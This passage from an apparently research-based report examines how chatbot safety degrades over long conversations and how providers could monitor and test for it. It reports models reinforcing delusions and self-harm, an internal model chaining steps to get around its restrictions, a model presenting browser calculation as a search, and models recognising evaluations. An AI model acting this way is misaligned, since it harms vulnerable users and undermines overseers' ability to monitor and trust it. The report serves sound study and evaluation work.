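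Grok's lower refusal rate did not necessarily make it more dangerous, because its ability fell too. Its success on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its performance on harmful ones also dropped severely. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. Interpreting a refusal rate therefore requires a measure of ability. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of a conversation, and GPT-4.1-nano did better when the filler was ordinary prose.

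Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of drift in activations, the large arrays of numbers a model produces as it works. They had three models with public weights play 275 characters, such as a poet, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across all the characters from the average when the model was behaving normally. The difference is a direction, the assistant axis, along which they could measure how close a reply was to the model's usual helpful persona.

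They next simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Models were more likely to answer harmful questions when they were further from the usual persona, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual persona until it endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

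But the number of turns may not have been the cause. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, much of the apparent drift may be a reaction to the conversation becoming more emotional.

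The researchers also tested a remedy called activation capping, which intervenes only when a reply is too far from the usual persona. If h is the activation, v is the axis (taken here to have length 1) and τ is the minimum acceptable position, the method replaces h with h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If the minimum is 10 and the current position is 7, the method adds 3 units along the axis; at 12, it does nothing. This reduced harmful replies to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall results on four tests of ability. However, none of the three models was among the most capable, and the researchers did not study models trained to reason before answering.

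*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a user's delusions, varying only how much of the same conversation they received. A researcher played a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation of 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens) with a ChatGPT model that increasingly encouraged the belief. Five other models then received the same 12 test messages after none of this conversation, after 50 turns of it, or after all of it. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored its risk from 0 to 3.

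GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, intervened more as the history grew, since it gave them more evidence that the man was unwell. They often mentioned the relationship that had developed and took responsibility for the earlier replies as if they were their own. Long conversations therefore do not always make models less safe. A regulator that tested only short conversations would have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the strengths of Claude.

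These results come from one fictional user, and the researchers collected a single reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm after using chatbots. It replayed parts of these conversations to newer models, and a judge model scored the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

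That increase of 11 percentage points is similar in size to the nine-point fall in the hypothetical test case, although Moore and colleagues deliberately selected conversations that had gone badly. In their analysis of GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm and about 4 points more likely to support a delusion. The analysis adjusted for how often earlier replies had done the same. They found no clear effect of length on replies that actively helped someone cause harm, which GPT-5.4 almost never gave.

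GPT-5.4 was still much safer than its predecessors overall, supporting delusions in 15.6% of the standard tests, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. So newer models can be far safer on average and still get worse as a conversation grows. The judge model is a source of error, because it agreed with human raters only 77.9% of the time.

The content of a conversation can affect a model's behaviour as well as its length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations in which users were distressed and deluded with matched ones in which they were only distressed. Among replies in which open models validated the user, 73% to 81% were unsafe in the delusional conversations and 28% to 38% in the others. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 performed better. Behaviour also does not always decline steadily. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a user's gradual slide into psychosis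 and found that most models moved back and forth between stages of recognising the problem. Only Gemini progressed steadily. For the other models, the result of a test at a single late turn could depend on which turn was chosen.

### Why long conversations cause problems

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be right.

One possible explanation for why models follow the system prompt less closely in long conversations is that they give it less attention. When a model chooses its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights in each part of the calculation add up to 1. Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share of this weight fell during a conversation. The share stayed nearly level within each reply and dropped between turns. This suggests that later tokens were not simply crowding out the prompt, which would have lowered the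 share with every new token. The researchers showed only that attention to the prompt declined along with how closely the model followed it, so they present the link as a hypothesis.

Earlier studies summarised in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also suggest that attention is not the whole explanation. They found that models get worse with length alone, even when the added text is blank space or is masked. Masking normally stops a model from attending to text, so the masked text can't take attention away from the rest.

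Laban and colleagues put more weight on early wrong assumptions. The models often gave a complete answer before they had all the facts, guessed at what was missing, and kept relying on those guesses even after the user had supplied the real information. Repeating all the known facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when it received the full instructions at once. Losing track of what the user had said therefore explains only part of its difficulty.

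Another explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies, because they learn to continue text consistently. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested this by replacing the first phase of an agent's task with a single message that repeated one token. The agents drifted less, which suggests that distance from the instructions does not explain drift on its own and that copying earlier patterns matters more. The handovers from GPT-4o-mini also support this explanation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs also shifted, by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

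Imitation also affects accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. In newer models, reasoning before each answer removes this effect, according to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. But reasoning did not solve the problem of wrong assumptions, since the two reasoning models Laban and colleagues tested did about as badly as the rest.

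In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keeping only the most recent turns also reduced errors, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on early information. Compaction, which keeps a summary of the older turns, is a compromise. However, Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Straight Arrow that it is unclear which facts a summary keeps, and that odd behaviour could carry over into it.

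Finally, models may do badly in long conversations because developers train them mostly on short ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suggested this might explain their results but did not test it. The best support comes from OpenAI, which trained a model on long tasks and saw an improvement.

### What companies have seen in use

Companies noticed these problems before most of the research existed. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, after users published long exchanges in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. It began to relax the limits within days. The episode shows that Microsoft considered long conversations enough of a risk to restrict its own product, but it doesn't show how quickly the replies got worse.

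OpenAI made a similar acknowledgement about ChatGPT on 26 August 2025, as Adam Raine's parents filed a lawsuit alleging that it assisted in the 16-year-old's suicide (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. It did not say how often this happened or after how many messages. The statement is still strong evidence that the problem was real, because a company facing such a lawsuit had little reason to exaggerate it.

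Two months later, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's replies about suicide that met the company's standards had risen from 77% to 91% after an update to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company's estimate for long, difficult conversations was higher, at more than 95%, but it came from a different test, so the two figures do not show that ChatGPT was safer in those conversations.

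In May 2026, OpenAI reported further progress on conversations in which the risk becomes clear only over time. After new training, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", and those in conversations about harming others improved by 16%. The company did not publish the underlying rates. If the first figure means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most about 67%, because a higher rate could not rise by half without exceeding 100%. That would be far below the 95% from the previous October. The new tests may have been harder, but the difference shows that a single percentage is weak evidence of how safe a chatbot is in long conversations.

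OpenAI also tested the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in a later chat.

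OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of long agent tasks. It describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. While staff were using it under supervision, the model sometimes got around its restrictions. In some cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

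OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them made it follow them for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

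Not all of these failures were drift. Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying, so it had more chances to do something wrong even if its behaviour never changed. Forgetting instructions, however, is an effect of length, and OpenAI's success in training against it suggests that developers can reduce it. But the company published no failure rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remains.

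### How far the tests resemble real conversations

Most of this research relies on simulated users, which may behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

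The direction of the error is hard to predict. Laban and colleagues believe their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated users always supplied the necessary facts eventually and rarely went off topic. But a simulated user that reveals exactly one fact at a time is more awkward than many real people, who may explain everything at once or correct a mistake as soon as they see it.

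Replaying real conversations avoids simulated users, but a newer model then has to continue from replies it might never have given. Most of the replies in the transcripts that Moore and colleagues used came from GPT-4o. If a newer model would have challenged a delusion at turn 5, the conversation might not have reached the same point by turn 100. Replaying the transcript could therefore make the newer model look worse than it would be in practice.

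Moore and colleagues' method may also underestimate the risk in some products. When they gave the conversations to GPT-4o again, it supported delusions in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen conversations that had gone badly. But they also point out that the original chatbots may have had system prompts and memories that the test lacked.

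Testing the product itself would remove part of this uncertainty, but researchers rarely do so. One exception, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), compared 20-turn conversations held through the API with ones held in the chat interfaces that people use, but these conversations were only a tenth as long as the one in the test case.

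## Whether monitoring can detect these changes, and at what cost to privacy

Researchers who simulate long conversations can choose their subject and length, but a company that monitors real use has to find the relevant conversations among millions of private ones. The company could probably detect a fall like the one in the test case, from 99% safe replies to 90% after 200 turns, but only by looking at long conversations about self-harm. Companies and outsiders can look for such changes mainly by rerunning fixed tests, running classifiers on real conversations, studying summaries of those conversations, or relying on reports from users and others.

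### Rerunning fixed tests

*PRISM* (2026) describes software that reruns a fixed set of tests every day on business chatbots on the Yellow.ai platform. If a test that used to pass now fails, the software drafts a new system prompt for a person to review. It should therefore detect drift between versions within a day if one of its tests covers the behaviour.

A single failure may be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how large a change must be before a test can reliably detect it. Kaplan asked two small open models every question twice, without changing the models, to see how much the results varied by chance. With thirty questions, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable fall in good behaviour was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always behaved well and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent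 models. With 35 questions from a standard benchmark of harmful requests, each in one wording, it was 11 to 23 points.

Kaplan counts a change as detectable if the test would find it 80% of the time, which requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors. For the test case, a tester who compares n short conversations with n long ones needs about 97 of each, the value of n at which 2.8 × √((0.99 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n) equals 0.09. A tester who compared only overall averages, before and after a fall from 99% to 98.9%, would need about 163,000 replies from each period. Fixed tests can therefore detect drift within a conversation with fairly small samples if the tester scores long conversations separately.

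The model's settings also affect what a test can find. Kaplan trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked it whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave acceptable answers about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. After releasing a model, companies change how much it reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, so a test at one setting may miss a problem that appears at another.

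Testers can also rerun whole conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and again in October. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. But tests of the API may miss changes to an app. According to Chauvin and colleagues, modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

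### Classifiers and rare failures

A classifier can score every real message or conversation as it happens and flag those with high scores. The company sends the flagged ones to a stronger model or a human reviewer, and tracks how many there are over time.

Failures are hard to monitor for because they are rare, as suicidal messages are. Suppose 0.1% of conversations go wrong, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 8% of its flags (900 out of 10,890) will be correct.

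This also makes the number of flags a poor measure of drift. If the share of bad conversations doubled to 0.2%, flags would rise by only 8%, to 11,780. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add even more flags, although the chatbot had not become any worse. That could easily happen if users took up a new subject that confused the classifier. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also missed real problems, flagging only 31% of conversations in one worrying group that involved unrestricted role play.

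Checking a sample of the flags solves much of this problem. In each sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, reviewers would expect to find about 83 bad ones before the doubling and 153 after it. A second classifier with the same error rates could do some of the reviewing. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 89% of the conversations that both flagged would be bad. The improvement would probably be smaller, because similar models tend to make mistakes on the same conversations.

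To detect drift within a conversation, the company also has to record the turn number of each reply. Selecting the relevant replies first makes the base-rate problem much smaller. In the test case, 10% of replies to people in crisis after turn 200 are unsafe, so about 91% of the same classifier's flags on those replies would be correct. The company still needs a way to identify people in crisis, and that step will also make errors.

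### Summaries of real conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts receive the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

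*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of harmful patterns in real conversations, used this tool to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

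The researchers found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was far higher for some subjects, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user in some way.

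These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. If the model had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would have produced a rate of 0.05%.

They did find signs of change within conversations. In most of the groups where the model risked distorting someone's beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, the model gave it, and the user built on the answer. But this doesn't prove that the model's behaviour drifted, because the model may have been equally agreeable throughout while the user's claims became more extreme.

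Changes between versions were hard to interpret for a similar reason. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and users may have become more vulnerable or more willing to confide in the model. Even with access to Anthropic's data, the researchers could not determine whether the rise came from changes in the models or in the users.

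Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran studies for groups at Stanford and Oxford and for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers received only aggregated results. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, so outsiders can use the tool to compare versions. The process was slow and took a lot of staff time.

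Outsiders also can't check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed the results for one of Oxford's questions because the question's wording had probably produced misleading categories. It warns that if researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. A safety study therefore has to let the model answer that there was no problem.

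### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has published a method that helps separate changes in the model from changes in its users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. They then had a new model write the next reply. Since the conversation up to that point was identical, a difference between the new reply and the original would come from the new model or from flaws in the replay. A judge model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers repeated the measurements on real traffic after release.

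The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this to the user as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the live service closely enough, which better engineering might correct.

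The method also can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The late failures in the test case would be much rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If that rate applies here, 1% of the replies to such messages come after turn 200, and 10% of those replies are unsafe, the late failures amount to one in 2 million messages. A random sample would need about 20 million messages to contain even 100 late replies to such messages. The largest services have enough data, but they would do better to select long conversations about self-harm and replay only those.

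### Reports from users and outsiders

User reports can reveal faults that a company's tests have missed. Claude's users were complaining about its 2025 serving faults weeks before Anthropic found the cause. But people are less likely to report a chatbot that encourages a false belief, and those drawn gradually into a delusion may well be the least likely to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, and to conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief.

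Third parties collect incidents in public databases, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria. A participant in the NIST workshops said that incident monitoring currently depends heavily on news coverage. The number of recorded incidents may therefore rise because journalists have become interested in chatbots.

### Conversations that providers cannot examine

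Many business customers have contracts that restrict what a provider may examine or keep. Anthropic left business and API customers out of its published Clio research. It runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. OpenAI's replay study left out business and API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If a counselling app uses a model under such a contract, the provider may be unable to study the conversations that matter most.

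The provider can still run fixed tests on the model, and the company behind the app can test the whole product. A classifier could also score each reply immediately and save only the score and the turn number, so nobody would have to keep the conversation. The wording of a customer's contract determines whether this is allowed.

Conversations split across sessions are harder to monitor. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one transcript at a time. If someone discussed the same delusion in ten chats of 20 turns, the researchers would have treated them as ten short conversations. Temporary safety notes like OpenAI's could help a company detect such cases, but linking a person's chats also makes that person easier to identify. Anthropic uses a new random sample for each study, and says it would reassess the privacy risks if it supported research that followed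 users over time.

When an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, runs on a private computer, only the user can observe it, so a duty on providers to monitor real use could not cover those conversations. However, the downloaded weights stay the same unless someone alters them, so earlier test results remain accurate for longer. Anyone can also test the model in conversations of any length its context window allows. Altered copies are a bigger problem because an individual could train one without telling anyone. Kaplan used only 6,000 training examples per model.

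### Models that recognise tests

Repeating a fixed test will not expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but nearly 100% of traditional tests, such as programming benchmarks.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Kaplan found that behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests, and cites a study in which models that mentioned being tested mostly behaved as usual. But Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An evaluator who can't rule out that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour has good reason to want evidence from real use.

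OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get that evidence, because companies usually can't share private conversations. OpenAI tried its replay method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates this accurate can detect a large change in a common behaviour, but not a nine-point fall in a rare kind of conversation.

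### The case against watching private conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, sometimes because they can't face telling anyone else. If they knew a company was analysing these conversations, some might stop, including people the monitoring is meant to protect. The method most likely to detect the fall in the test case would single out long conversations about self-harm, which are among the most revealing a company holds. At the rates in the earlier example, staff who reviewed every flag would read 11 harmless conversations, flagged by mistake, for each bad one.

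A monitoring system can also be put to new uses. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company has banned spammers and people reselling access to Claude this way. A government that required companies to monitor conversations could later demand the names of the users behind the results. If it also required companies to keep conversations as evidence, hackers and courts could obtain more of them.

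Removing names does not fully protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. An attacker who could add chats to the data and knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that such systems need formal mathematical guarantees of privacy.

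Anthropic had commissioned a team at Imperial College London to audit the results from its outside studies. The team spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but extremely difficult, partly because it doesn't publish the dates of a sample until the study is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn enough about a study in advance. They also found that fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them. The audit is reassuring about what an outsider can learn from the published results, but it doesn't address the attack with planted chats, because the auditors worked only from those results.

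EU data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong incentive to make their results anonymous. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which Anthropic uses as a benchmark, require that nobody be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer anything specific about them. Even if the published results meet these conditions, the company needs a legal basis for processing the personal data used to produce them. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. This respects users' choices, but people who refuse may use the chatbot differently.

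### What counts alone would reveal

A company could detect drift without publishing descriptions of anyone's conversation. It could have a judge model score replies on its own servers and keep only the month, the subject, the approximate turn number and the score. It could publish, for example, that 100 of 1,000 replies after turn 200 to people in crisis were unsafe in June, compared with 10 of 1,000 in short conversations. These figures would show the whole fall in safety in the test case.

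Counts need some protection too. Anthropic's appendix describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which reveals that exactly one person was highly frustrated. One solution is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results look nearly the same whether or not they include any particular person. Tamkin and colleagues found this difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it works well for simple counts. If a company counted at most one reply per person, it could add noise that typically changed each count by one or two, which would hardly obscure the difference between 100 unsafe replies and 10.

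The company would still have to analyse private conversations to produce the counts, so people who object to any analysis would still object. Counts also can't be used to determine why replies got worse, or whether the late conversations were simply harder. Answering those questions requires controlled tests, which don't use anyone's private conversations.

### Who could do what

The provider of a chatbot can use all of these methods. It can run long tests on the complete product before and after each update, score real replies by turn number, and replay old conversations with a new model. It can also have reviewers check a small sample of conversations from users who have consented, to measure how often the judge model is wrong.

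A deployer can rerun tests of its own product every day, and may be the only company allowed to examine its users' conversations. But a small deployer will rarely have 100 long conversations about suicide to compare, so it will have to rely mainly on simulated ones.

Outside evaluators can use simulated users or public chats to test long conversations. The EU's Code of Practice provides for their access to models but not to real conversations, so they depend on programmes like Anthropic's for evidence about actual use.

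A regulator doesn't need to store users' conversations either. It could require companies to report counts by conversation length and state which version each result is for, and it could inspect how they produced the counts. It could also check the results with its own simulated conversations. If a company reported that 99% of its chatbot's late replies were safe, but only 90 out of 100 were safe in the regulator's simulated conversations of 200 turns, the regulator would have good reason to demand an explanation.

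## What a standard for long-context evaluation would have to specify

A regulator can use its own simulated conversations to check a company's figures only if the two tests are comparable. The voluntary standards published or drafted so far don't ensure this, since none is known to specify a conversation length. A new standard could draw on two kinds of tool that researchers have built: long-context benchmarks, which test whether a model can find and use information in a long text, and multi-turn audit tools, which test how it behaves in a conversation.

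### What existing tests measure

In the simplest long-context benchmark, the model has to find a fact, such as a "magic number", hidden in a long irrelevant text. Models soon did this almost perfectly, so in *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) added harder tasks, such as tracing a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) back to its value. They ran 500 examples of each of 13 tasks at six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest at which it still beat the score that Llama 2 7B, a small model, got at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half beat that score at 32,000.

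A model can sometimes find a hidden fact by matching words in the question to words in the text. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that shortcut. In a test of this kind, the text might mention that someone lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question would ask who has been to Paris. *NOLIMA* also set each model's threshold at 85% of its own score on short texts.

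These benchmarks show how to vary length systematically, but they measure capability. Hsieh and colleagues supplied the opening words of each answer to stop models from refusing, whereas a safety test often needs to measure whether they refuse. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that RULER has become too easy for the leading models, and uses a newer benchmark, OOLONG, that they have not yet mastered.

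Audit tools do score conduct, and the best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has since handed over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An auditor model is given a short instruction, called a seed, and generates a user and a situation. It then exchanges messages with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds, including one about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode, and 38 scoring dimensions.

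A Petri audit ends after 30 turns by default, but the weakness in the test case appears at turn 200. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach when the model resists. This helps find failures but makes it hard to estimate how often they would happen in use. Meridian Labs suggests a companion tool, Bloom, for measuring one behaviour.

The turn limit can affect a comparison between models. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on differently filtered data and used Petri to compare them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, one filter improved the score in audits of 30 turns (2.91, against 2.95 without filtering) but worsened it in audits of 10 turns (2.98, against 2.93). The differences are tiny, but a standard that left the limit open would let a company choose whichever limit favoured its model.

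Two academic studies used longer conversations. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and asked the same test questions after each cut. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) had a second copy of each model persistently press the first for dangerous medical advice or information about weapons, while a classifier scored every reply.

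In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, models playing a character refused more unsafe requests as the dialogues grew longer, but in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the end. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that nobody was pressing the models in the first study. Describing a test only as "a long conversation" is therefore too vague.

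| Test | How it varies length | Same items at short and long context | Scores conduct | Tests the full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | Same kinds of task | No | No |
| NoLiMa | Set numbers of tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Ten points in dialogues of over 100 rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salmani and Lewis | Every reply up to the 51st | No | Yes | No |
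| Petri | Up to 30 turns by default | No | Yes | Possible with an add-on |

### The model or the product

A standard must state whether testers examine the model by itself or the product people use. The system prompt alone made a large difference to Claude Fable 5.1's test results on suicide and self-harm. The product matters even more in very long conversations, because its software controls how much of the conversation the model receives.

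*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on tasks so long that the software repeatedly replaced the history with a summary. In one benchmark, the agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or build on the original code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and the tenth omitted about two.

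The loss hardly showed in the agents' scores. For the two models with million-token windows, when compaction started made no measurable difference to performance, because an agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files. The rules, however, existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A user's early disclosure of suicidal thoughts is probably more like those instructions than like a file, since it usually exists only in the chat.

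*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) presents CONPACT, a test of whether a summary retains a user's side constraints and whether the model then follows them. A safety standard could use the same method with a disclosure in place of the constraints, and require testers to record how many summaries preceded each reply.

Products with memory also need tests that span several chats. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of such benchmarks, notes that no RULER task involves a second interaction or a persistent store of information.

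Testing the product is becoming easier. According to Anthropic, an add-on to Petri called Dish runs an audit with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Outsiders often lack both, though the AI Office already receives the system prompt under the EU's Code of Practice. The best rule is probably to test the product, and also the bare model if other companies can build on it. Otherwise a good classifier on the company's own website could hide a weakness from customers who use the model without it.

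### Length in tokens, turns and hours

A standard would have to specify conversation length in both tokens and turns, because neither measure can replace the other. The number of tokens determines when a conversation fills the context window and when compaction begins. Each turn is another chance for the user to press the model and for the model to fail. A person who pastes in a long novel may use more than 100,000 tokens in one turn.

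Elapsed time matters because products may treat an idle session differently, as the Claude Code bug of March 2026 showed. Some tests should therefore include pauses like those of real users, but testers don't need to run every conversation in real time.

Rao and colleagues describe even the common terminology of monitoring as nascent. The word "turn", for example, can mean a single message or a full exchange. Salmani and Lewis count each message separately after the first, so a conversation at their depth of 101 contains 51 replies. If a law required tests up to "turn 200", one company might run 200 exchanges and another 100.

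A standard could tie the longest test to the advertised context window or to how people use the product. In the test case, a turn takes about 400 tokens, so a million-token window holds about 2,500 turns, but few people talk for that long. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that their dialogues of just over 100 rounds were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a public collection of chats. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, the remaining 0.01% would be 10,000 a day, and people in crisis could well be overrepresented in those conversations.

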